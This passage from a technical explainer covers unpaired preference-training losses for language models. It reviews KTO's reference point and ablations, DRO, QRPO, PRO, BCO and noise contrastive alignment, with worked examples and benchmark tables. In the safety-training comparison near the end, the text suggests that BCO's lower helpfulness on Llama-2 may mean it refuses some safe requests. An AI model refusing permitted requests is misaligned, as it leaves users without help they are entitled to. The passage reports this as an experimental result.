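Fixing the reference point at zero lowers the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K, 3.6 on BBH and 2.2 on TydiQA, but by less than half a point on each of the other three tests. Averaged over all six, a little more than half of KTO's improvement over the starting model remains, so in this experiment the estimated reference point contributes somewhat less than the rest of the loss. Even the largest drop, on GSM8K, may be partly chance. Every GSM8K score in these tests is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. If so, the drop amounts to eight questions, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

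The concave version replaces 1 − σ with −log σ, the function that DPO uses. This turns the loss into binary cross-entropy, with β(r − z0) as the classifier's score. The loss no longer saturates when the reward strongly contradicts the label, so the desirable answer with r = −60 in the worked example would have a weight of about 0.1 instead of 0.0002. Compared with standard KTO, the concave version scores 11.0 points lower on GSM8K and 9.4 points lower on BBH, but higher on TydiQA (36.6 versus 31.2).

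The linear version has the most extreme result, a BBH score of 6.1. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe this version as risk-neutral, but it also removes the influence of z0 and the reference model on training. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so an answer's weight no longer depends on its distance from the reference point, and z0 and the reference model drop out of the gradient because both are treated as constants. Training then pushes good answers up and bad answers down with constant force, and nothing stops the downward push because a log-probability can fall without limit.

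The sweep of β supports this explanation. At β = 0.01 the logistic curve is nearly straight close to the reference point and keeps over 90% of its maximum slope at 60 nats, yet that version scored 49.8 on BBH. The linear version's collapse therefore probably happens because its slope doesn't shrink at large distances, though the published scores can't confirm this without a record of how far the implied rewards moved. The linear version still stayed slightly above the starting model on MMLU and well above it on AlpacaEval 2, so the model had not broken down altogether.

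A linear function can work in other settings. *Linear-DPO* (2026), which studies paired training for image generators and similar models, finds that a linear function gives a steady training signal there, while with the logistic function the model can stop learning too early. The paper says the logistic function suits language tasks, where the gradient can usually be allowed to fade once the model clearly separates good answers from bad ones.

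Ethayarajh and colleagues also varied β and λ_D while keeping λ_U at 1. The standard values are β = 0.1 and λ_D = 1, and each of the other rows changes one of them.

| Setting | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| β = 0.01 | 57.3 | 54.0 | 33.2 | 49.8 |
| β = 0.50 | 58.3 | 45.0 | 32.7 | 51.8 |
| λ_D = 0.50 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| λ_D = 0.75 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
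| λ_D = 1.33 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| λ_D = 2.00 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

The standard setting leads on MMLU and BBH, but five of the six alternatives do better on HumanEval. The setting λ_D = 0.50 comes closest to human loss aversion, since it weights undesirable examples twice as heavily as desirable ones and the human estimate is 2.25. However, it has by far the worst BBH score in the sweep. Weighting desirable examples more heavily also lowers BBH, but by much less.

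All these results come from one model trained on one dataset for one epoch, and Ethayarajh and colleagues report no error bars. They also used DPO's usual learning rate to keep the comparison with DPO fair, so the ablations test KTO at about a tenth of the learning rate they recommend for it.

### Training without a reference model

Standard KTO needs the reference model's probabilities as well as the trained model's, and keeping both models in memory is expensive. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a version that assumes the reference model gives every possible answer the same probability. If there are N possible answers, the implied reward becomes log π(y|x) + log N. The KL divergence becomes log N − H, where H is the entropy of the trained model's answers, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Subtracting removes N:

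r − z0 = log π(y|x) + H

Ethayarajh and colleagues write this formula with a minus sign in front of H, but their own definitions give a plus. Since −H is the average log-probability of the model's own answers, the formula with the plus sign compares an answer's log-probability with that average, which serves as a baseline even without a reference model.

In standard KTO, every answer starts at the reference point with the maximum weight. Without a reference model, an answer to which the model gives low probability starts below the reference point. At β = 0.1, an answer that starts 60 nats below the model's average has only 1% of the maximum weight. A good answer that is unusual for the model may therefore have little effect on training.

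The version without a reference model, using λ_D = 1.75, scored 47.5 on GSM8K and 51.6 on BBH. Both scores were below standard KTO but above the starting model, and it beat standard KTO on TydiQA. The experiment changed λ_D as well as removing the reference model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the removal. This version was also more sensitive to the loss weights, and setting λ_D to 1.5 or 2.0 lowered its GSM8K and BBH scores by several points.

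Ethayarajh and colleagues compare this version with ORPO, a paired method from Hong and colleagues (2024) that also works without a reference model. In their fuller results, the KTO version leads on four of the six tests, including by 11 points on GSM8K. The two tie at 29.5 on HumanEval, and ORPO scores higher on TydiQA, at 38.5 against 36.8, so their claim that the KTO version strictly outperforms ORPO doesn't quite hold. The KTO version also uses less memory, since a batch of single answers is half the size of a batch with the same number of pairs.

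Hugging Face's KTO trainer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole dataset before training begins. This saves memory without changing the loss, because the reference model does not have to stay loaded during training.

### Settings in practice

According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, affects KTO's results more than any other setting. They find that the best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO, and recommend starting at 5e-6 (0.000005), compared with DPO's default of 5e-7. They attribute this to KTO's rewards, which, after subtracting the reference point, tend to be much smaller than the reward gaps in DPO.

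Smaller gradients don't fully explain KTO's higher learning rate. At the first step, KTO gives an answer a weight of β/4, where DPO gives β/2, so KTO's gradients do start out smaller. But AdamW, the recommended optimizer, scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant difference. The higher learning rate is better supported as a result of tuning than as a consequence of the formula.

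*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* recommends a β of 0.01 to 0.10 for larger models that have been through SFT, and 0.10 to 1.00 for smaller models that go straight to KTO. For Llama-3 8B, it recommends 0.05 after SFT and 0.10 without it. For Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, it recommends 0.10 and 0.50 respectively. Skipping the extra SFT stage on the Qwen model raised its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 13.01% to 16.63% but lowered its BBH score from 32.39 to 20.41, so the best configuration depends on the task.

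The package page of Hugging Face's *TRL* lists the KTO trainer among the library's main trainers, next to those for SFT, DPO and GRPO. Its defaults differ from the paper's advice in several places:

| Setting | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Hugging Face's default |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | start at 5e-6 | 1e-6 |
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW |
| β | 0.01 to 1.00, depending on the model | 0.1 |
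| Batch size | 8 to 128 in total | 8 per device |
| λ_D and λ_U | both 1 by default | both 1 |
| Epochs | 1 in the ablations | 3 |

These defaults belong to a development version that followed release 1.10.0. The library changes quickly, and release 1.12.0 is already out.

Hugging Face advises that the learning rate should typically not exceed 1e-6 at β = 0.1, and should be lower when β is lower. But Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 5e-6 for Llama-3 8B at β = 0.05. Hugging Face's rule is consistent with the gradient, which fades later when β is low, so a high learning rate has more time to move the model away from the reference model. Hugging Face also gives a wider recommended range of 5e-7 to 5e-6, which includes both starting points. A short sweep between 1e-6 and 5e-6 is safer than relying on either default. For small datasets, Hugging Face recommends training for more epochs rather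 than using a rate outside its range.

Batch size matters especially in KTO because the program estimates z0 from each batch. An estimate needs at least two examples, and Hugging Face recommends at least four per step. Combining several small batches into one update does not improve the estimate, since each small batch still produces its own poor one. Hugging Face also recommends an effective batch size of 16 to 128, so the default of 8 on a single device is too small. Users need to change the class weights when one label is much more common than the other.

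Hugging Face's trainer logs rewards as β · r, before subtracting the reference point, and logs the estimate of z0 separately. For the answer with r = 5 in the worked example, the log would show 0.5, while the loss uses 0.3. Hugging Face treats a growing margin between the average rewards of desirable and undesirable answers as a sign of improvement. But the margin also grows when both averages fall and the undesirable one falls faster, so the average for desirable answers is worth checking on its own.

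## Setting the baseline without a pair

KTO has no second answer to compare against, so it measures each implied reward against a reference point, z0. Ideally, z0 would be the KL divergence on each prompt, but computing that requires generating new answers throughout training, which Ethayarajh and colleagues rule out as too slow. They instead use a faster estimate, which is imperfect and gives every prompt in a batch the same baseline.

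### Estimating z0 from a batch

The program works on one microbatch at a time, meaning the examples that a device processes together. It pairs each prompt with the answer to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first answer. It then averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero:

z0 = max( 0, average of r(x_i, y_(i+1)) )

Here is the calculation for an invented batch of four:

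| Prompt | Answer taken from | Log-probability, trained model | Log-probability, reference model | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | example 2 | −118.0 | −119.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | example 3 | −140.2 | −139.8 | −0.4 |
| 3 | example 4 | −96.1 | −98.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | example 1 | −131.0 | −131.2 | 0.2 |

The average is 0.8, so z0 is 0.8 for all four examples. If the first prompt's own answer is desirable and has an implied reward of 5, it counts as a gain of 4.2 nats. If the average had been −0.5, z0 would be 0 and the gain would be 5.

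No gradient flows through z0. If it did, training could lower the loss on a desirable answer by making the mismatched answers less likely, without changing the probability of the desirable answer.

The mismatched pairs require an extra forward pass, since the program has to score text it otherwise wouldn't. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept the extra computation because a prompt's own answers make a poor sample. People often chose those answers as clear examples of good or bad, so training moves their rewards unusually far. If the four answers above had implied rewards of 5, −8, 6 and −9 on their own prompts, the average would be −1.5, and it would change with the mix of labels in each batch.

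The estimate can be too low because it uses mismatched answers that the model would not write, such as an egg recipe in reply to a tax question. The true KL divergence averages over the model's own answers, many of which have become more likely during training. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that the model may learn to make an undesirable answer less likely after any prompt, which lowers the estimate further.

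Replacing negative averages with zero raises the estimate, which is an error in the opposite direction. If two batches give averages of 0.5 and −0.5, their mean is 0, but after the replacement it is 0.25. The two errors need not cancel, though the replacement does make the estimate vary less from batch to batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the bias by noting that people also judge against whatever examples come easily to mind, but this argument about psychology gives no reason to expect better training.

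At the usual β of 0.1, moderate errors in z0 hardly matter. Changing z0 from 0 to 0.8 raises the gradient weight of the answer with r = 5 by only 2%, compared with 39% at β = 0.5. This may partly explain why fixing z0 at zero made little difference on half of the benchmarks in the KTO ablations.

The method breaks with a microbatch of one because shifting a single answer pairs it with its own prompt. z0 then equals the answer's own implied reward whenever that reward is positive. For example, a desirable answer with r = 5 has z0 = 5 and a gain of zero. However high its reward rises, the answer stays at the reference point and keeps the maximum weight, so the loss never saturates. Hugging Face's trainer therefore requires more than one example per device. It also requires sequential sampling, which reads the examples in a fixed order, to keep the mismatched pairs stable.

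Ethayarajh and colleagues say one can skip the estimate and set z0 to 0 if KTO starts from a model already trained with SFT on the desirable answers and uses that model as the reference. Such a model has little left to learn from the good examples. KTO mostly moves probability from the bad ones to many other answers, so the divergence stays small and the estimate soon approaches zero anyway. They consider the estimate necessary if there was no SFT, or if the SFT data was not part of the KTO data.

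Hugging Face's trainer also offers an unpaired variant of the APO-zero loss that does not estimate the divergence. The documentation recommends it when the desirable answers are better than what the model writes by default.

### The exact baseline for good-or-bad labels

A better estimate of z0 would still leave the prompt offset in place. For labels of 0 and 1, the offset has a simple formula. Let q be the chance that an answer from the reference model gets a good label on the prompt. Z(x) is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's answers, and R is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so the offset is

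V(x) = β log( 1 − q + q · e^(1/β) )

The symbol V(x) comes from Richemond and colleagues, who write τ (tau) for β. Under the optimal model, an answer's implied reward is (R − V(x))/β. With β = 1 this gives:

| Good answers before training (q) | Baseline V(x) | Implied reward of a good answer | Implied reward of a bad answer | Good answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.07 | −0.93 | 96% |
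| 50% | 0.62 | 0.38 | −0.62 | 73% |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.84 | −0.16 | 23% |

On an easy prompt, a good answer is unremarkable and should gain only 0.07 nats, while a bad one is a clear failure. On a hard prompt, a good answer should gain 0.84 nats and a bad one should barely move. A baseline shared by both prompts cannot produce these different results. If it is set halfway between the two extremes, at 0.55, a good answer gains 0.45 nats on either prompt, which is about seven times the right amount for the easy prompt and about half the right amount for the hard one.

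The mismatch grows as β falls. At β = 0.1, a good answer should gain 0.11 nats on the easy prompt and 2.30 on the hard one. The KL penalty is so weak at this setting that the optimal model gives almost all its probability to good answers, so each must gain about −log q.

In the earlier example with eggs and sourdough, users liked both egg answers and neither sourdough answer. So q is 1 on the egg prompt and 0 on the sourdough prompt, V(x) takes the same values, and training should leave the probabilities of all four answers unchanged. The exact baseline stops training from rewarding the hasty egg answer just because the prompt is easy. But it doesn't help training favor the careful egg answer, which is better, because both egg answers have the same label.

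Even if z0 matched the KL divergence exactly, it would not give these baselines. The divergence measures how far the model has moved on a prompt, while the offset reflects how good its answers were to begin with. At the optimum with β = 1, the divergence is larger on the hard prompt (0.07, against 0.03 on the easy one), but the offset is larger on the easy prompt (0.93, against 0.16 on the hard one).

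Richemond and colleagues criticize KTO for assuming that the partition function is the same for every prompt in the batch. Matrenok and colleagues say instead that KTO drops the partition function, because it maximizes a model of human utility rather than fitting the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. Their description is closer to how the loss works, since KTO has no target level for an answer's reward. Either way, two good answers in the same batch with equal implied rewards get equally strong pushes, even if one prompt is easy and the other is hard. BCO, which trains the model as a good/bad classifier, also uses one shift for all prompts.

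### Learning the baseline

The most direct remedy is to predict V(x) from the prompt. Richemond and colleagues do this in Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO). A second neural network reads the prompt and outputs a baseline, and both networks train on one squared error:

DRO loss = ½ · ( R(x, y) − V(x) − β r(x, y) )²

The error is zero when the answer's scaled implied reward equals its reward minus the baseline, as it does for the optimal model. Richemond and colleagues prove that only the optimal model with the exact baseline brings the loss to zero for every answer. The proof assumes that the data includes every answer the reference model could write, which no real dataset does.

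A single answer per prompt can be enough because the second network generalizes. Its training data may include only one answer about collapsing sourdough, but it includes many other baking questions. At the first training step every implied reward is zero, so the best prediction is the average reward for prompts of that kind. If the reference model generated the data, that average is q. A good answer then exceeds its baseline by 0.1 on the easy prompt and by 0.9 on the hard one. As the implied rewards change, so do the predictions, ideally moving towards the exact values of 0.93 and 0.16.

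Another difference is that KTO keeps raising the probability of a good answer, though with fading strength, while DRO raises it only to a definite level. If the probability overshoots that level, DRO's gradient lowers it again.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline only reduces noise. The current model writes the answers, and because its probabilities always sum to one, an error in the baseline cancels on average. With a fixed dataset it doesn't cancel, and a wrong baseline changes the model that training arrives at. Richemond and colleagues bound the damage. For any answer, the log-probability differs from the optimal one by at most 2/β times the largest value of

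| error in V(x) | · | 1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x) |

where μ is the model that wrote the data. The bound is zero if the baseline is right, and also if the trained model still matches the source of the data. It grows as the model moves away from that source, so a poor baseline may do the most harm late in training.

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on two T5 models from Google, using UltraFeedback. Google's PaLM 2 judged pairs of answers to 5,000 test prompts.

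| Comparison | T5-Large (770 million parameters) | T5-XL (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| DRO preferred to the SFT model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO preferred to the SFT model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO preferred to KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

DRO's lead over KTO is many times the reported standard deviation of about one point. KTO had a tuning advantage, since Richemond and colleagues tried three values of β for it on the smaller model but ran DRO at β = 1 by default. On that model, DRO's worst setting in a separate sweep still beat the SFT model 70.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% for KTO's best setting.

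The experiment is nevertheless weak evidence about thumbs-up data. DRO had more information, because it trained on UltraFeedback's numerical scores, while KTO got only a good-or-bad label based on whether the score was above the batch average. That cut-off was a baseline shared across prompts, so mediocre answers to easy prompts could count as good, and the best answers to hard prompts could count as bad. Richemond and colleagues got KTO's best result with a β of 5, the highest value they tried and far above the range its developers recommend, so their search may have missed a better setting. They report no separate search over KTO's learning rate, the setting that matters most for it. DRO's lead also shrank on the larger model, and the researchers say that their study covers few tasks and only small models.

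One of their ablations tests the baseline more directly. They trained DRO on T5-Large with a single baseline value for each batch and compared it with the standard version after 10,000 steps of each. The single-value version beat the SFT model 72.1% of the time, and the standard version beat it 76.6% of the time. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the standard version won 54.9% of direct comparisons between the two. Since the loss and the data are the same, this is the best evidence here that a shared baseline hurts performance, though only moderately.

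DRO's second network needs extra memory and its own training. Richemond and colleagues tried to avoid this by having one network produce both the answers and the baselines, but the win rate against the SFT model fell from 76.6% to 55.5%. They also tested a version with no baseline network. It measures the variance of the errors across the batch, whereas the exact loss would measure it across several answers to one prompt. This version still beat the SFT model but did worse than standard DRO. It also returns to the shared baseline, since measuring variance across a batch amounts to subtracting the batch average.

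### Replacing scores with ranks

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), a method from Matrenok and colleagues, avoids estimating Z(x) by changing the reward. Before training, the reference model generates a few answers to each prompt, and a reward model or a checking program scores them. An answer's new reward, R_q, is the share of these reference answers whose scores it matches or beats. For example, an answer that matches or beats 18 out of 20 has a reward of 0.9.

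This puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale, because the best answer to a hard prompt ranks as high as the best answer to an easy one. It also makes the partition function computable. If scores vary continuously, the ranks of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Z is then the average of e^(t/β) for t between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt:

Z = β · ( e^(1/β) − 1 )

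The loss is the squared difference between R_q − β log Z and β r(x, y). At β = 0.1, the baseline β log Z is 0.77, so an answer with a rank of 0.9 should end up with an implied reward of (0.9 − 0.77)/0.1 = 1.3 nats, and one with a rank of 0.5 with −2.7. Only the top 23% of the reference model's answers should become more likely. At β = 0.01, the baseline is 0.95, and only the top 5% should become more likely.

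One constant is enough for all prompts because the ranking already adjusts for their difficulty. The remaining error comes from estimating the rank. With n reference answers, the standard error of the rank is √(R_q(1 − R_q)/n). For a rank of 0.9, this is 0.30 with one reference answer and 0.07 with twenty. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.07 in the rank shifts the target by 0.7 nats.

The number of reference answers worth generating depends on which model wrote the training answers. Matrenok and colleagues found that performance kept improving with more reference answers when the reference model had also written the training answers, but that one to three were enough when a stronger model had written them. An answer that beats nearly everything the reference model produces ranks close to 1 however many reference answers it is compared with.

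The main tests involved training 225 models for each method. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, the best QRPO version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 49.8% after training on UltraFeedback. DPO scored 39.4%, and SimPO, a paired method that uses no reference model, scored 47.0%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, all three scored 38.8%. On LeetCode, QRPO's solutions passed an average of 32.7% (±1.0 points) of test cases, and DPO's passed 30.2% (±1.4 points).

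Matrenok and colleagues found that training on single scored answers can match or beat training on pairs. They did not test KTO, so their results don't show how much a prompt-specific baseline adds to it. They left it out partly because it departs so far from the KL-penalized objective and partly because an earlier study had found it weaker than DPO and SimPO.

The method also depends on scores with many possible values. With good-or-bad labels, every good answer has a rank of 1 and every bad answer a rank of 1 − q. The difference between them is only q, so the ranking weakens the signal most on hard prompts, where the model has the most to learn. On the hard prompt with q = 0.1, the ranks are 1 and 0.9, and with β = 1 the target for a good answer falls from 0.84 nats to 0.09.

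Matrenok and colleagues give a formula for rewards with few possible values, using counts to estimate how often each value occurs. They include it for completeness and leave open how noisy the result is. With 0 and 1 labels, one could also keep the original reward, estimate q by counting and use the exact formula for V(x). Hard prompts are a problem here too, because if q is 0.1, ten sampled answers contain no good one 35% of the time. The estimate of q is then 0, and at β = 0.1 the target for a good answer becomes 10 nats instead of 2.3.

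Before QRPO training starts, the reference model has to generate between 1 and 20 extra answers for each prompt, and a scorer such as a test suite or a reward model has to rate them. A log of past user ratings doesn't cover these new answers, so a company with only such a log would first have to train a reward model on it.

### Taking the paired loss apart

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, start from DPO and look for the part of it that needs no pair. Take two answers to one prompt, let d be the gap between their scaled implied rewards, and let p be the chance that raters prefer the first answer. The average DPO loss for this pair can be rearranged:

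−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) = −(p − ½) · d − ½ · [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ]

The preference p appears only in the term −(p − ½) · d. Since d is the difference between two rewards, this term splits into one piece for each answer. Averaged over all other possible answers, the piece for an answer y is −β · s(y) · log π(y|x), where the score s(y) is the chance that raters prefer y to a random other answer, minus ½. An answer that wins 80% of its comparisons has a score of 0.3.

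The bracketed term doesn't use preference labels, so one can apply it to answers that nobody has rated. With its factor of −½, it is smallest when d is zero, so minimizing it keeps the trained model close to the reference model. Guo and colleagues call it the regularizer.

With good-or-bad labels, the score becomes the label (1 for good, 0 for bad) minus the average label for that prompt. If 90% of a prompt's answers are good, a good answer scores 0.1 and a bad one −0.9. If 10% are good, the scores are 0.9 and −0.1. DRO's baseline network should reach the same averages at the first step, but here they are computed directly from the labels.

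That works only if the prompt has several labelled answers. With just one, the label equals the average, so the score is zero. Averaging over many prompts instead brings back the shared baseline. Guo and colleagues also describe using the labels directly as +½ and −½, which has the same weakness because the score doesn't depend on the difficulty of the prompt. The decomposition therefore doesn't remove the prompt offset for logs with one rating per prompt.

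The full regularizer sets a fixed level for probabilities. DPO applies the regularizer only to the gap between the two answers in each pair, so both can become less likely without penalty. Guo and colleagues prove that with the full regularizer, if an optimal model exists, its probabilities for all unrated answers change by the same factor. The probabilities of good answers change by a larger factor, and those of bad answers by a smaller one. The unrated answers therefore serve as a baseline, as the second answer does in a pair.

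The full regularizer covers every possible answer, and sampling more answers would be slow. Guo and colleagues say sampling is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training. Their method, Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), avoids this sampling by treating all unrated answers to a prompt as one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the rated answers. A typical long answer has a tiny probability, perhaps e^(−100), so the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly 1 under both models and an implied reward of almost zero. For long answers, PRO's regularizer therefore compares each answer's implied reward with about zero.

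The strength of the regularizer, α, is an additional setting. If nearly all other answers have an implied reward of zero, the condition for the optimum is approximately

α · ( σ(β r) − ½ ) = weighted score of the answer

where the weight compares how often the answer occurs in the data with how often the regularizer samples it. For a weighted score of 0.3, α = 1 and β = 0.1, the implied reward settles at 13.9 nats, and with α = 2 it settles at 6.2. The left side can never exceed α/2. If α is too small, no model satisfies the condition and the answer's reward keeps rising, so α has to be large enough for an optimum to exist.

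PRO needs neither a second network nor extra answers, so it takes the least compute of these methods to run, although it requires tuning α. Guo and colleagues report that it works about as well with one desirable answer per hundred undesirable ones as with balanced labels. In the abstract of the published version, they claim that PRO consistently outperforms existing methods for paired, binary and numerical feedback. In the preprint's introduction, they more cautiously describe its results as comparable to or better than those of DPO and several specialized methods.

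## Training the model as a good/bad classifier

A separate baseline for each prompt requires an extra network, extra answers or several labels per prompt. Binary classifier optimization (BCO) avoids these requirements by going back to one baseline for all prompts, which it computes from the labelled answers. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model as a classifier that predicts whether an answer has a good label.

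The classifier's score is the scaled implied reward, s = β · r(x, y), and σ(s) is the predicted chance of a good label. The loss is binary cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label:

desirable answer: loss = −log σ(s)

undesirable answer: loss = −log σ(−s)

If β = 0.1, an answer with an implied reward of 20 nats has a score of 2 and a predicted 88% chance of being good. Its loss is 0.13 if the label is good and 2.13 if the label is bad.

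### An upper bound on the DPO loss

Jung and colleagues justify this loss by proving that it is always larger than the DPO loss on the same answers. Let a be the scaled reward of the preferred answer in a pair and b that of the other. The proof takes three lines:

DPO loss = −log σ(a − b) = log( 1 + e^(b−a) )

cross-entropy = −log σ(a) − log σ(−b) = log( (1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^b) )

= log( 1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b ) > DPO loss

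The last step holds because e^(−a) and e^b are both positive.

The cross-entropy has a separate term for each answer, so computing it doesn't require knowing which answers belong together. It is also an upper bound on the DPO loss, which does require pairs, so training on single labels lowers that upper bound. This argument assumes that good and bad answers come from the same mix of prompts, and BCO reweights the prompts when they don't.

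The ceiling can be far above the DPO loss, as these pairs show:

| Scaled rewards (preferred, other) | DPO loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy after subtracting the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 3, 1 | 0.13 | 1.36 | 0.63 |
| 13, 11 | 0.13 | 11.00 | 0.63 |
| 1, −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The last three pairs have the same gap, so DPO gives them the same loss. Cross-entropy also depends on where the two rewards lie relative to zero. In the second row, the classifier gives the bad answer a 73% chance of being good, and this mistake accounts for nearly all the loss.

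Training starts at the values in the first row, with a cross-entropy of 1.39 and a DPO loss of 0.69. The bound guarantees that the DPO loss is below its starting value only once the cross-entropy has fallen by half. Until then, experiments have to confirm that lowering the cross-entropy tends to lower the DPO loss.

### The reward shift

Subtracting the same number δ from both rewards leaves the DPO loss unchanged and can tighten the bound. The excess in the third line of the proof becomes e^(δ−a) + e^(b−δ). The product of these two terms doesn't depend on δ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at the midpoint δ = (a + b)/2. For rewards of 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2, and the cross-entropy falls from 1.36 to 0.63. With the midpoint shift, the cross-entropy exceeds the DPO loss by at most 0.69. The gap is largest when the two rewards are equal and shrinks towards zero as they move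 apart.

Single labels don't reveal the midpoint of any pair. Jung and colleagues substitute the midpoint of two averages:

δ = ½ · (average s of desirable answers + average s of undesirable answers)

The baseline δ is a moving average that blends values from each new batch with those from earlier batches, so one unusual batch doesn't move it far. The final loss uses s − δ in place of s.

If the rewards of desirable answers average 1.2 and those of undesirable ones average −2.0, BCO's baseline δ is −0.4. KTO's reference point can't go below zero, so when training lowers the rewards of both groups, only BCO's baseline falls with them. BCO also needs no extra forward pass, because it reuses rewards that the loss already requires. Ethayarajh and colleagues had avoided using a prompt's own answers in KTO's reference point because the rewards of those answers move unusually far. BCO reduces this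 problem by giving the two labels equal weight in the baseline, however many examples of each are in the batch.

A constant shift still can't remove the prompt offset. Suppose the good and bad answers to one prompt have scaled rewards of 3 and 1, and those to another have −1 and −3. The good answers average 1 and the bad ones −1, so δ is zero. The cross-entropy stays at 1.36 for each prompt, while subtracting 2 from the first prompt's rewards and adding 2 to the second's would reduce it to 0.63. Training then pushes hardest on the bad answer to the first prompt and the good answer to the second, because their rewards are on the wrong side of the shared baseline, even though the model already ranks both pairs correctly.

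### Testing the shift

Jung and colleagues tested the shift on paired data in a 2024 draft of their paper. Every prompt in paired data has one good and one bad answer, so any benefit can't come from correcting a difference between the prompts of good and bad answers. They used UltraFeedback and Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human choices between assistant answers, with the base models StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B. After SFT on the preferred answers, they trained each model for one epoch and measured how far its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose above the SFT model's.

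Plain cross-entropy did worse than DPO. Adding the shift clearly improved it for both models on both datasets. With the shift, it beat DPO in two of the four combinations, StableLM on Anthropic-HH and Mistral on UltraFeedback. KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on Anthropic-HH. The published version covers four base models, and Jung and colleagues again report that BCO performs on par with DPO on paired data.

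The draft gives exact figures for a different test, which compared answers from StableLM, trained on single labels, with answers from GPT-3.5. The shift raised StableLM's win rate from 12.18% to 13.75% without prompt reweighting, and from 14.84% to 16.16% with it. These gains are small, and the draft reports no error bars for them.

The comparison with KTO is less reliable than the comparison with plain cross-entropy. The draft used a learning rate of 1e-6 for every method, a fifth of the starting rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. The draft's result also conflicts with their ablations, in which the concave version of KTO, which is cross-entropy with z0 in place of δ, did worse than standard KTO on AlpacaEval 2. The choice of baseline may explain the conflict, but the two experiments also differ in models, data and learning rates. Settling the question would require running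 both losses with both baselines under the same settings.

### What the classifier learns

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, work out where these losses lead with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. For BCO the result is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [ p_good(y|x) / p_bad(y|x) ]^(1/β)

where p_good and p_bad are the distributions of good and bad answers to the prompt. An answer gains probability in proportion to how much more common it is among good answers than among bad ones, raised to the power 1/β.

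KTO's solution is a step function that puts all the probability on answers that are more common among good answers than among bad ones, whether the difference is slight or large. BCO's solution is smoother, but at β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so an answer that is twice as common among good answers has its weight multiplied by 1,024. The practical difference between the two methods may therefore be small.

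Haldar and colleagues also show that the lowest possible BCO loss is log 4 (1.39) minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between good and bad answers, which measures how easily they can be told apart. The loss can approach zero if good and bad answers never overlap, but it can't improve on its starting value if they are indistinguishable.

This derivation assumes a classifier that can give any score to any answer. A language model's scores are constrained because its probabilities for each prompt must sum to one. Suppose a prompt has two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, and β = 1. If the first answer makes up 75% of good answers and 25% of bad ones, the model can produce the ideal scores only if the shift δ is −0.51. For a second prompt where those shares are 90% and 10%, δ must be −1.52. One value of δ can't satisfy both prompts, so in general BCO reaches this optimum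 only approximately.

Another problem is that the ratio becomes infinite for an answer that never occurs among the bad ones. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) identifies this as a source of instability in methods that estimate the ratio directly, and replaces the ratio with a bounded version. Its method also learns from single labels and makes no assumption about how people form preferences.

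Haldar and colleagues compared BCO and KTO on safety training. The good answers were helpful replies to safe prompts and refusals of harmful ones, and the bad answers were the reverse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in the AdvBench test set that got an undesired answer. The win rate measures general helpfulness against KLDO, a third method from the same paper, with GPT-4o as the judge.

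| Model | Attack success, KTO | Attack success, BCO | Win rate, KTO | Win rate, BCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.27% | 4.66% | 52.19% | 45.27% |
| Llama-2-7B (after SFT) | 3.27% | 0.00% | 46.58% | 32.19% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.23% | 1.73% | 18.83% | 12.64% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.38% | 3.08% | 46.11% | 54.80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.96% | 0.58% | 50.09% | 53.60% |

BCO resisted attacks better than KTO on all five models, but KTO was more helpful on three of them. On Llama-2, BCO blocked every attack, but its win rate was 14 points lower than KTO's, which could mean that it also refused some safe requests. The experiment provides little evidence about the smooth optimum, because refusals and helpful replies are so easy to tell apart that a step function would work almost as well.

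### Noise Contrastive Alignment

Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) trains a classifier on a different task, which gives a score of zero a definite meaning. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, imagine drawing an answer from either the optimal model or the reference model, with equal chances. The classifier has to say which model wrote it. By Bayes' rule,

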